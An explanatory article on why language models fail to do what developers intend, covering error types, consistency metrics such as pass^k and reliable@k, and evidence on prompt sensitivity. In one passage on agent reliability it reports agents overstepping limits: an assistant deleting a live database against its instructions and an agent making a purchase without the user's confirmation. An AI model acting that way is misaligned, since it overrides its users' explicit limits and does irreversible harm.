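# How prompt reliability and instruction-following errors change as language models improve

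## From what a developer wants to what the model does

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers who build products on these models, such as a travel adviser or a customer-support assistant, steer them mainly by writing instructions in ordinary language. Prompt reliability is the degree to which those instructions produce the behaviour the developer wanted, each time and for every customer. Newer models follow instructions much better than those of a few years ago, but they still do things their developers did not want, either because they fail to follow the instructions or because they follow them exactly and the instructions were wrong.

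### Prompts, and how models learn to follow them

A *prompt* is the text a model receives to act on, including instructions, examples and background material. In ordinary software, a developer writes a program first and feeds it data later. *Specifications* (2024) points out that a prompt contains both, such as the instruction "sort these numbers in ascending order" followed by the numbers.

In a commercial application, the developer writes a *system prompt*, the standing instructions for every conversation. Customers add their messages, and any tools the model uses, such as an order database, add their results. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, a guide for developers, recommends putting reusable instructions in a "developer message" at the start of the input. According to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026), system prompts typically set limits, user messages typically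 request actions, and tool results are usually plain data. But whether a tool result is plain data depends on context, so the model has to work out which parts of a prompt are instructions. For example, an email asking for project details is something to report if the user wants a summary of new emails, but it becomes a request to act on if the user wants them answered.

Someone chatting with a model can retry until an answer is good enough, but a developer's prompt has to work in situations the developer never sees. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe in *What Prompts Don't Say* that such prompts can run to thousands of words.

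Models learn to follow instructions in stages. After initial training, a model only continues the text it receives. Its makers then train it on example conversations with good replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a public document on intended model behaviour, describes the conversation format as a list of messages in which the model plays only the assistant. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards the better ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) adds one or more *constraints* to an ordinary request, each a single requirement, such as a word limit, that a short piece of code checks. For requirements that code cannot check, *AdvancedIF* (2025) uses a rubric, a list of criteria for that particular prompt,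 and trains a second model to grade answers against it as a human expert would. Both methods reward answers for meeting written requirements, so a developer's unstated wish affects the score only if whoever writes the rubric thinks of it.

### Three places to go wrong

Three steps separate what a developer wants from what a customer sees. The developer writes down an intention, the model interprets the text, and the model produces an output. The *intent gap*, the difference between what the developer wanted and what the model does, can arise at any step.

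In a hypothetical example, a shop's support assistant has one line about refunds in its system prompt: "Refund orders under 30 days old." A customer places an order on day 0, receives it on day 25, and asks for a refund on day 31. The developer meant to give customers 30 days from delivery, so this customer qualifies with 24 days to spare.

The assistant refuses because the order is 31 days old and the instruction covers orders under 30 days. The model read the instruction in its most natural sense and followed it correctly, but the instruction never mentions delivery. This is a *specification error*, a fault in which the text omits, misstates or contradicts what the developer wanted.

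Now suppose the developer rewrites the line as "Refund orders delivered less than 30 days ago", and the assistant refuses again because it took "delivered" to mean handed to the courier, which happened on day 0. A shop clerk would have understood the new sentence. This is an *interpretation error*, in which the model misunderstands an adequate instruction.

The model may also interpret its instructions correctly but fail to carry them out, which is an *execution error*. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Here, the model reasons that the parcel arrived six days ago and that the shop owes a refund, but then refuses the refund in its reply.

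The customer receives the same refusal in all three versions, so a developer can learn little about the cause from a log of bad outcomes, even though the remedies differ. Rewriting the line fixes the specification error and may help with a misreading, but it is mostly irrelevant when the model had already reached the right answer.

*Instruction following* is the extent to which a model's output satisfies the prompt's text, so improving it directly reduces only errors of interpretation and execution. A model free of both kinds of error could still refuse this customer every time under the original wording, because nothing in the refund line or the customer's message shows that the shop counts from delivery. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or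 intent.

A model can still guess a requirement that the prompt leaves out. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice, writing product descriptions) and left some of them out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations, as in the late parcel example. The models tested dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest guessed best, so current models probably do better. But even when a model guesses correctly, the prompt still lacks the requirement, and the error can return when the model or the prompt changes. A model can also check with the user. According to OpenAI, when intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. This depends on the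 model detecting that something is missing, which it may not do here because "under 30 days old" looks clear.

The developer also does not always have a settled intention to write down. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, a 2023 paper on interfaces to language models, divides the user's difficulty into knowing what the model can do, knowing how to say what is needed, and knowing what to expect of the output and how to judge it. In the user study of *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025), some participants saw bulleted lists they had not asked for, liked them, and changed their prompts to request them. The shop's developer may well not have thought about slow parcels until this customer wrote in.

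Even short prompts written by specialists can contain specification errors. IFEval is a widely used test of instruction following, with 541 prompts whose constraints can be checked by code. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had to repair several of these prompts in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. One prompt required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas word for word and also to avoid commas. Another required the letter "o" at least six times, but the scoring program required fewer than six, so a model that followed the prompt failed the test.

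The line between specification and interpretation is partly a matter of judgement, since it depends on how much a reasonable reader should fill in. Interpretation and execution are easier to separate, at least when the correct interpretation is known. Kariyappa and Suh separate them using the model's written reasoning. They study prompts with conflicting instructions and assign each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong: the reasoning missed or misstated an instruction, it resolved the conflict incorrectly, or it was correct but the output still broke the rule. Only the last is an execution error in the sense used here; the others are interpretation errors. The mix varied widely with the model, the task and the length of the conversation. This classification is approximate because written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes.

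In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) showed AI agents (models that operate software or machines over many steps) a video demonstrating an unusual rule, asked a multiple-choice question about the rule in a separate copy of the conversation, and then let the agents do the task. GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions about computer tasks correctly but succeeded on only 57.7% of the matching runs. With a simulated robot, the figures were 98.0% and 19.6%. Knowing the rule was clearly far from enough to complete the task. Some of the gap comes from the difficulty of long workflows and fine manipulation, which no rewording would fix. Picking the right option from a list is also easier than working out the rule unaided, so a few of the failures may come from the agent misunderstanding the rule.

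### Measuring reliability

So far the refund assistant has answered one message once. Once deployed, it will handle the same situation thousands of times, and its behaviour can vary for two reasons.

One is chance, because a model generates text piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from the likelier candidates. The same prompt can therefore lead a model to grant a refund one day and refuse it the next. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set it to zero on every model that supported this and repeated each task five times, but outcomes still varied. The remaining variation at temperature zero comes from the hardware and its scheduling, because rounding errors depend on the order of calculations, which can change with the load on the server. Developers using GPT-6.2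 cannot turn the randomness down because the model no longer supports the temperature setting.

The other reason is wording. If one customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan", the model may treat the two requests differently (the example is from Rabanser and colleagues). *Prompt sensitivity* is how much results change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning.

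Two of the four measures that recur in this literature are the *average pass rate* and the *spread*. The average pass rate, the most common of the four, is the share of all runs that succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, a 2026 study of repeated runs, argues that researchers too often compute it from a single run per task. The spread is the pass rate under the best wording minus the pass rate under the worst.

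*Pass^k* (say "pass hat k") is the chance that all of k repeated runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents that work under written return and refund policies. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. Suppose the assistant handles the late parcel correctly in nine runs out of ten. Its average pass rate on that case is 90%, but its pass^5 is 126/252, or 50%. The older measure pass@k gives the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best. A large gap between the two, as *Claw-Eval* (2026) puts it, indicates a model that can sometimes complete a task but cannot do so consistently.

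In Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, had an average pass rate of about 61% and a pass^8 (the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task) of about 25%. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time, so it must have succeeded nearly always on some tasks and rarely on others. A second language model played the customer and worded its messages differently in each run, so this pass^8 reflects both chance and changes in wording.

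Dong and colleagues' *reliable@k* is the share of test cases in which a model passes all k closely related versions of a prompt. Some versions only rephrase the original. Others add a harmless constraint or change the task slightly, such as from "at least 400 words" to "around 450", so the measure covers more than prompt sensitivity. Reliable@k can also fall well below pass^k. Llama-3.3-70B passed 92.1% of the original IFEval prompts, but its pass^10 was 85.6% and its reliable@10 was 71.0%.

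A toy example shows what an average can hide. The developer tests two models as the shop's assistant, both with the corrected refund line. Each model gets the same three cases, with four wordings of the customer's message per case, and runs once on each wording.

| Case | Correct outcome | Model A, wordings 1 to 4 | Model B, wordings 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived day 25, writes day 31 | Refund | pass, fail, fail, fail | pass, fail, pass, pass |
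| Arrived day 3, writes day 12 | Refund | pass, pass, pass, pass | pass, pass, fail, pass |
| Arrived day 3, writes day 40 | No refund | pass, pass, pass, pass | pass, pass, pass, fail |
| Average pass rate | | 75% | 75% |
| Spread across wordings | | 33 points | 33 points |
| Reliable@4 | | 2 of 3 cases | 0 of 3 cases |

The two models have the same average and the same spread, but their failures are distributed differently. Model A has one weak spot, the late parcel, which the developer can find and work on or hand over to a person, while Model B can fail anywhere. Rabanser and colleagues make the same criticism of accuracy scores, which cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. A developer who tested only the first wording would have found no fault in either model.

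Each cell records only one run, so the table also doesn't show whether Model B failed because of the wording or by chance. Dong and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by having models always choose the most probable next piece of text. If a model doesn't have this setting, the developer has to run every cell several times.

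## Three views of what better models change

Vendors and researchers broadly agree that newer models follow instructions better, but they disagree about how this affects the intent gap. Some expect most of the gap to disappear as models get better at working out what people mean. Others expect average scores to rise while rare, unpredictable failures persist. A third group expects most remaining failures to come from the instructions themselves. Few people hold any of these views without qualification.

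### The shrinking-errors view

On the *shrinking-errors view*, wording and prompting skill matter less with each generation of models. Early users learned tricks, such as telling the model to play an expert or adding "think step by step", because a plain request often gave poor results. If a model interprets the plain request correctly, the tricks no longer help.

In a July 2026 interview, Diana Hu of Y Combinator asked Boris Cherny, who created and heads Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, whether people still need to do much prompt engineering. According to Search Engine Journal's *Head Of Anthropic’s Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important*, Cherny recalled that "prompt engineer" had been one of the most popular job openings a year earlier, that "context engineer" came next, and that such waves "come and go". He said the skill now is "less about prompt engineering"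 and more about finding a task that seems slightly too hard for the model and giving it a way to check its own work.

Cherny's example was a request to rewrite Anthropic's desktop app in Swift, an Apple programming language. The prompt told Claude to run the old app, take screenshots, compare them with the new version pixel by pixel, and keep going until it was done. Cherny said that engineers with years or decades of experience often go wrong here because they over-specify and try to make the model do the task exactly as they would, and recommended treating the model like a coworker.

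The article's headline goes further than Cherny did, since he still recommended prompting, but as a repair after the model fails. He told users to watch where the model struggles and fix the problem with "better prompting", a skill (a file of instructions the model loads when needed), or a connection to information it lacks. According to Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he advised developers to delete their custom instructions every six months and restore a constraint only where the model fails repeatedly.

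The Swift prompt could also be short because the old app served as the specification, with every screen showing what the new version had to look like. A developer writing a refund policy for the first time has no existing version to point to. The rewrite had been running for more than two weeks when Cherny described it, so the example shows that a simple prompt can keep an agent working that long, but not yet that the result was right.

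Anthropic explained its reasoning more fully the same month in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). In it, staff member Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. The old prompt told Claude to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. This was wrong for some users and some very complex code, but Anthropic accepted this because earlier models wrote so many incorrect comments. The new prompt tells Claude to match the comments, naming and style of the surrounding code.

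The best argument for this view is probably that whoever writes a fixed rule has to guess about cases they have not seen, whereas the model can see the actual case. Once the model's judgement is good enough, the rule does more harm than good.

Anthropic sells these models and benefits if customers believe they need little expertise to use them. Cherny and Shihipar know the models unusually well, but they draw mainly on programming, where existing files supply much of the context and tests catch many of the mistakes.

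### The lagging-reliability view

On the *lagging-reliability view*, average scores rise faster than consistency, so a model can score much higher on tests and still be too inconsistent to work unsupervised.

In a paper first released in February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University note that many agents still fail in practice even though accuracy on standard benchmarks is climbing quickly. For example, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. These incidents show that agents can pass their developers' internal assessments and still fail badly, but not how often this happens. The researchers' own tests are meant to address that question, and they found only small reliability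 gains over 24 months of model releases.

They blame the habit of judging an agent by its average success rate. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also ask whether a system behaves the same way every time, copes with changed conditions, fails in predictable ways, and does limited harm when it fails. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and an average score for flights would be of very little use in judging whether an aircraft meets it.

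A product needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its output. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, but nobody reviews a support assistant's refusal before the customer reads it. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. The researchers reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks, and that harder benchmarks will keep appearing as models improve. The point about benchmarks is weak for developers, because a fixed job, such as applying a shop's refund policy, does not get harder when a new benchmark is published. Failures on that job might well become too rare to matter much.

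Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss this possibility in *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the study. They argue that unsupervised high-stakes work needs success rates between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. For a shop with 10,000 refund requests a month, these steps would cut failures from 1,000 to 100 and then to 10. They admit that their claim about difficulty is an expectation, and that a straight line through their own data would reach full reliability in about three years.

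They define accuracy by how often an agent fails and reliability by how it fails, so an agent that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent on it. If the next model succeeds half the time, its consistency on that task drops to the minimum, although customers are better off. Reliability by this measure can therefore improve slowly even while the number of failures falls sharply.

The group has less commercial interest in the answer than a vendor does. Its funders include Princeton, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving. OpenAI and Google, whose models it criticises, provided computing credits. But Kapoor and Narayanan have argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy gradually, and a lasting reliability gap would support that argument. The researchers say they chose their metrics before running experiments so that their expectations could not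 influence the choice.

### The specification view

On the *specification view*, as models follow instructions more closely, the remaining intent gap comes mostly from the prompt's wording. A model that reads the shop's original refund line loosely might refund the late parcel anyway, so the developer never learns that the line is wrong. A stricter model refuses the refund, and the developer blames the upgrade for a fault that was already in the prompt.

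OpenAI made an early version of this argument in 2025. According to its *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, the model follows instructions more literally than its predecessors, which inferred intent more liberally. A companion guide on moving old prompts to GPT-4.1 gives the example "Do not include irrelevant information," which leaves the model to decide what is irrelevant, so it may drop essential details or keep too much. The guide suggests naming the main topic and listing what to exclude, such as personal anecdotes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* extends the warning to contradictory instructions, which can hurt performance more when a model follows instructions closely, because it spends effort trying to reconcile them.

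OpenAI presents GPT-4.1's literal reading of prompts mainly as an advantage, saying that one clear sentence is almost always enough to correct the model. OpenAI also has an interest in blaming its customers' prompts for errors. But a sentence that worked with the old model fails with GPT-4.1 partly because OpenAI chose to train the new model to read literally.

Researchers in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with establishing what a system should do, independently reached a similar position. *From Specifications to Prompts* (2024) states that "prompts are expressions of requirements." *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions* (2026) adds that these requirements are usually ad hoc, and that many developers struggle to find the right level of detail. Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, which people don't notice they have. *The Impact of GenAI on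 the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes prompt writers who frequently had to add such knowledge after the model produced something they did not intend. Prompt writers must therefore judge which requirements to write down and which, such as replying in the user's language, can safely stay unwritten. If prompting is mainly a matter of this judgment, requirements engineering becomes more important.

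Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, tested whether people can be taught to state requirements in prompts. They argue that software can increasingly supply phrasing tricks, but people still have to supply customised requirements. Thirty people new to prompting looked at examples of an application in use, such as a trip adviser, and wrote a prompt to reproduce it. Those who then practised stating requirements improved by 20% on a second test, compared with 1% for those given conventional prompt training. Running the prompts through an automatic optimiser did not eliminate the difference. When the researchers switched from GPT-4o to the stronger o3-mini, the outputs reflected the written requirements more closely, but the requirements were still needed.

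The study is small and uses old models. Its participants also copied behaviour they could see, so it shows that people can learn to state a visible requirement, but not that they would have thought of the slow parcel.

### Where the views fit together

All three views can be right about the same product. Suppose an old model gets 100 of 1,000 refund conversations wrong, 40 because of faults in the prompt and 60 because it misreads the prompt or makes a mistake in following it. A new model gets only 40 wrong, 30 because of the prompt and 10 because of its own mistakes. Total failures have fallen by 60%, as the shrinking-errors view implies, while the share caused by the prompt has risen from 40% to 75%, as the specification view implies. If the 10 failures caused by the model are unpredictable, Rabanser and colleagues would still advise against leaving the assistant unsupervised.

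Shihipar holds two of the views at once. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) was published less than three weeks before the post about the shortened system prompt. In it, Shihipar calls Fable the first model where the quality of the work is "bottlenecked by my ability to clarify its unknowns", meaning whatever the prompt leaves unsettled. If instructions are too specific, Claude follows them even when changing course would be better. If they are too vague, it falls back on common industry practice, which may not suit the task.

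A much shorter prompt can also be a better specification. Yang and colleagues found that models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing developer prompts even when the prompt left them out, so developers evidently write down a lot that models do anyway. Cutting text can also remove contradictions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found this kind of specification error in transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, where single requests contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments".

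Part of the dispute between Cherny and the Princeton group depends on whether a task's result is easy to check. An agent that can compare screenshots and try again only has to succeed eventually. *Specifications* distinguishes a statement of what a task should accomplish from a "solution specification", the information needed to verify the result. Cherny's Swift prompt supplied both. The refund assistant has no solution specification, because nothing in the conversation shows that a refusal was wrong.

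The remaining conflict is that Cherny and Shihipar expect better models to rely more on judgement, whereas OpenAI described GPT-4.1 as a better model that infers less. These tendencies lead to opposite results when a prompt omits a requirement. Which tendency a model shows depends on the vendor's training choices as well as the model's capability, so it may differ between vendors and change from one release to the next.

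The table shows what each view implies for the four questions the evidence can address. Its entries follow from the arguments above, though the views' proponents have not stated all of them. A *regression* is a case that worked before the model or prompt changed and fails afterward.

| Question | Shrinking-errors view | Lagging-reliability view | Specification view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does rewording still change results? | Less and less, until phrasing hardly matters | The average effect shrinks, but some cases still flip between success and failure | Harmless rewording matters less; small changes of meaning matter more |
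| Do failures fall as instructions multiply? | Yes, and developers need fewer instructions | Models follow each instruction more often, but following all of them every time improves more slowly | Yes for clear, compatible instructions; the remaining failures come mostly from conflicts and gaps |
| Does obeying the text mean doing what the developer meant? | Increasingly, because models infer what the text leaves out | Usually, but the same gap gets different guesses on different runs | Only where the text is complete; literal following can widen the intent gap |
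| Do old prompts work on new models? | Mostly, though much of their text becomes unnecessary or gets in the way | Average scores rise, but scattered regressions remain | Complete prompts carry over; prompts that relied on the old model's guesses break |

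## Does rewording a prompt still change the result?

Early tests found that trivial changes to a prompt could greatly affect a model's score. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, reviews several of these tests. Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between prompts with the same meaning. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks, tested 20 models, and found that the ranking of the models depended on the paraphrase. Cao and colleagues found that larger size did not make models in Meta's Llama 2 family more consistent. The 70-billion-parameter model scored higher on average than the 7-billion one, but its scores varied slightly more between prompts (a standard deviation of 0.156 against 0.133), and the scores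 for its best and worst prompts were up to 45 points apart.

All three studies appeared in 2024 and tested models that few developers would choose today. Some of the variation may also have come from how researchers scored the answers.

### Is it the model or the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from how tests score answers. Many tests apply a rigid rule, such as looking for an answer in a fixed format. Others ignore what the model writes and compare the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. Under a rigid rule, a correct answer in an unexpected form is marked wrong. Rewording a prompt can change the form of the reply, and therefore the score, even when the answer stays the same.

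The study tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six sets of questions, using 12 prompt templates for each set. The templates varied the instructions, the labels on the answer options and the way they asked for a reply. Where possible, the study scored the results both by the usual rules and with a second language model, which judged whether each reply matched the correct answer in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's small Gemma 2 model ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also changed much less between templates, with an average correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.30 (1 means the same order every time).

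Scoring by well-written code can be just as stable as scoring by the judge. The scoring program for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, simplifies expressions and recognises equivalent ones, and its scores varied about as little as the judge's.

However, a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Human raters marked replies to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, where the average had barely moved, the 12 replies to a question were either all correct or all incorrect 86% of the time. The other 14% of questions had a mix of correct and incorrect replies, but the differences between templates largely cancelled out in the average. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the outcome was the same under every template for 52% of questions. Across all six sets, it was the same for 73%.

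Hua and colleagues treat the 73% as evidence that templates have minimal effect, which is reasonable when comparing models by their average scores. A developer has more reason to worry, because each customer sees one answer to one wording, and on about a quarter of these questions the wording could determine whether that answer was right. However, the raters looked only at small models, and some of the questions were very hard.

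Scoring can also hide sensitivity. Sadrieh points out that when a test compares the probabilities of the answer options, the model is marked right as long as the correct option stays slightly ahead, even if rewording greatly changes the text the model would write. In Sadrieh's thesis, the gap between the best and worst wordings was smaller under this method than when the written answers were scored. Hua and colleagues, however, found that the same method exaggerated sensitivity. The difference may be due to Sadrieh having trained the models to give short answers in a set form.

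A rigid rule is also right for some applications. Suppose the shop's refund assistant passes its decision to a program that accepts only "refund" or "refuse". The reply "Yes, we can refund this order" would fail, although any person would understand it.

The way answers were scored probably explains much of the most dramatic early results, but not the changes in individual answers. Tests of format requirements largely avoid this problem because code can check directly whether, for example, an answer has fewer than 400 words.

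### Ten versions of the same request

Dong and colleagues released such a test, IFEval++, in December 2025. They first took 48 prompts that set a word limit, varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten, and gave the resulting prompts to Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. A change as small as "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail.

The full test has 541 cases, each with an original IFEval prompt and nine variants written by a language model. Three variants rephrase the prompt, three add a harmless requirement that the scoring ignores, and three change a constraint or the task. A second language model checked the variants against the scoring code and rejected those that did not match. When the researchers planted errors in 3,000 prompts, this checker caught 2,997 of them.

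They tested 46 models. The table compares an early one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GPT-5, which did best.

| Share of cases passed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 61.6% | 95.9% |
| Original and three rephrasings | 48.4% | 90.4% |
| Original and three with an extra requirement | 41.0% | 86.5% |
| Original and three with an altered constraint or task | 37.8% | 88.7% |
| All ten versions | 27.9% | 78.4% |

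The improvement is larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. Going from one prompt to all ten lowers GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 33.7 points and GPT-5's by 17.5 points, so the absolute drop has roughly halved. As a share of each model's starting score, the drop has shrunk by two thirds, from 54.7% to 18.3%.

GPT-5 fails 4.1% of the original prompts, about a ninth of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 38.4%, but it fails at least one version in 21.6% of cases, almost a third of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 72.1%. The smaller drop on the second measure is not by itself evidence for the lagging-reliability view, because it would also appear if failures were independent. In that case, a model with GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure rate would fail at least one of ten prompts about 99% of the time, and a model with GPT-5's rate would do so 34% of the time, which is also about a third as often.

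The same arithmetic can test whether GPT-5's failures really are random. If each version had an independent 95.9% chance of passing, the chance of passing all ten would be

$$0.959^{10} \approx 0.66.$$

GPT-5 passed all ten prompts in 78.4% of cases, well above the 66% expected if failures were independent, so its failures must cluster. If the variants are as easy as the originals, GPT-5 failed about 222 of the 5,410 prompts. Independent failures would have affected about 185 of the 541 cases, but only 117 had any. If the variants are harder than the originals, those 117 cases contained even more failures, and the clustering is stronger.

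Clustering helps developers because trying a few wordings has a good chance of exposing a weak spot, as with Model A in the refund example.

Rewording alone has a smaller effect than the total suggests. Adding three rephrasings lowers GPT-5's score by 5.5 points, compared with 9.4 for extra requirements and 7.2 for altered ones. Rephrasing lowers GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 13.2 points. Dong and colleagues suggest that a rephrased prompt still asks for the same response, whereas a new or altered requirement makes the response harder to plan and write. On this account, rephrasing mainly risks interpretation errors, while the other changes also make execution errors more likely.

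Some of GPT-5's 5.5 points may be due to chance. The researchers removed randomness where they could, but Rabanser and colleagues note that users cannot set the temperature of models that reason before answering. Dong and colleagues separated the effect of changing the prompt from that of chance for four open models, including Llama-3.3-70B, and found that changing the prompt lowered all four models' scores more than chance did. Qwen3-8B, for example, passed all ten runs of the same prompt in 71.0% of cases, but passed all ten versions of the prompt in only 58.8%.

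Consistency depends on more than a model's average score and size, and how a company trains its model evidently matters a lot. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B lost only 3.2 points when prompts were reworded, less than GPT-5, although it is older and does not reason before answering. It passed all ten versions of a prompt in 71.0% of cases, while its predecessor of the same size did so in 57.1%. Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts but seventh when models had to pass all ten versions.

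The scoring objection has little force here, since a program that counts words can score an answer correctly however the model phrases it. The test may still include a few faulty variants. GPT-5 passed every version in 78.4% of cases, so those prompts must be possible to satisfy, but faulty variants could explain some of its failures in the rest. The program also doesn't check quality, so a dull blog post of the right length passes.

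Dong and colleagues also tested ways to predict which prompts will fail, so that developers could reword them in advance. Asking two small models how confident they were worked little better than guessing. A simple classifier based on the models' internal states did better. Given one prompt that the model would follow and one that it would not, it ranked them correctly about 76% of the time, which is still too unreliable to depend on.

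Training helped only when the examples resembled the test. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B passed all ten versions in 34.8% of cases. After 200 training steps on further variants of IFEval prompts, it passed all ten in more than 45%, whereas training on a general set of instructions made it slightly worse. The researchers removed only exact duplicates of the test prompts from the training set, so it is unclear how much the model would improve on other requests.

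The most effective remedy was to generate several answers and keep one that passed the code check. With three attempts per prompt, the small Qwen3-4B outperformed Llama-3.3-70B. Gains levelled off at around 12 attempts. This method requires a program that can check whether an answer is good, which is easy for a word limit but not for most of what a support assistant writes. More reasoning before the answer usually helped as well, though it made Qwen3-32B less reliable.

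### Do stronger models vary less?

Other studies disagree about whether sensitivity falls as models improve. In August 2026, Qin, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, reported that it does fall with size. They examined 50 open models by measuring how combinations of words in a question contribute to the model's score for the correct answer. For example, "green hand" is an idiom for a beginner, so the two words together have an effect that neither has alone. To isolate this effect, the researchers hide words from the model and calculate

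$$I_{\{\text{green},\,\text{hand}\}} = v(\text{green},\text{hand}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\varnothing),$$

where v is the model's score when it sees only the words in brackets, and ∅ means that it sees none of them. They then make a trivial change to the template around the question, such as "Answers" to "ANSWERS", and measure how much these effects change.

The internal effects changed less in larger models, in models with supervised fine-tuning, in models that use all their parameters for every piece of text, and when prompts included worked examples. But many of these effects shifted even when the model's answer stayed the same, so this measure can improve without any customer noticing a difference. The study covers only multiple-choice questions.

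Sadrieh's results, which do come from written answers, mostly agree. When a question was reworded, answers from models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters varied several times as much as those from models with 8 billion. However, the gap between the best and worst wordings narrowed with size in the Llama family but widened in the Qwen family. Sadrieh also trained the larger models by a different method, so size may not be the only cause.

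The evidence from agents is less encouraging. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and divided the agents' accuracy on the paraphrases by their accuracy on the original tasks, capping the result at 1. This ratio still varied substantially among 15 models, and the latest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, generally improved only modestly. The same agents mostly coped well when tools timed out or data formats changed.

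The ratio is an average, so it can hide changes on individual tasks. It is also imprecise for the customer-service tasks, because the researchers used only the 26 that were free of known errors, and each one accounts for nearly four points of accuracy.

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) gave 61 different prompts to ten models that accept images as well as text. The scores of the two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, varied more than those of the eight open ones, even though the closed models were among the strongest tested. The researchers attribute this to the closed models following instructions more closely.

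Some of their prompts change the meaning, which makes this explanation plausible. One tells the model to act as a careless student who overlooks details and often makes mistakes. A model that obeys will get more questions wrong, and this counts as sensitivity in the study. Another prompt states that there is a 25% chance that option A is correct. The closed models also answered questions about only 100 videos, while the open ones answered 4,000, so chance affected the closed models' scores more in that part of the test.

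Much of the disagreement arises because the studies make different changes to the prompt. A new model that is better both at ignoring capital letters and at obeying an added sentence would look steadier in Qin and colleagues' test and more sensitive in Ismithdeen and colleagues' test. The specification view predicts this combination, but two closed models from 2024 are limited evidence for it. Agents may be a separate case because a small difference in how an agent reads its task can affect every later step.

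### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a test by Google researchers. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Questions within a family differ in details such as names, clause order or picture layout, and may have different correct answers. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

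The main score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, calculated by multiplying its pass^4 scores on the four questions. This standard is harsh, since one mistake in a model's 24 answers to a family's questions lowers its score for that family to 5/15, or 33%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average family score was 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, at 92.4%. The models differed more in consistency than in accuracy. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the family score. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes.

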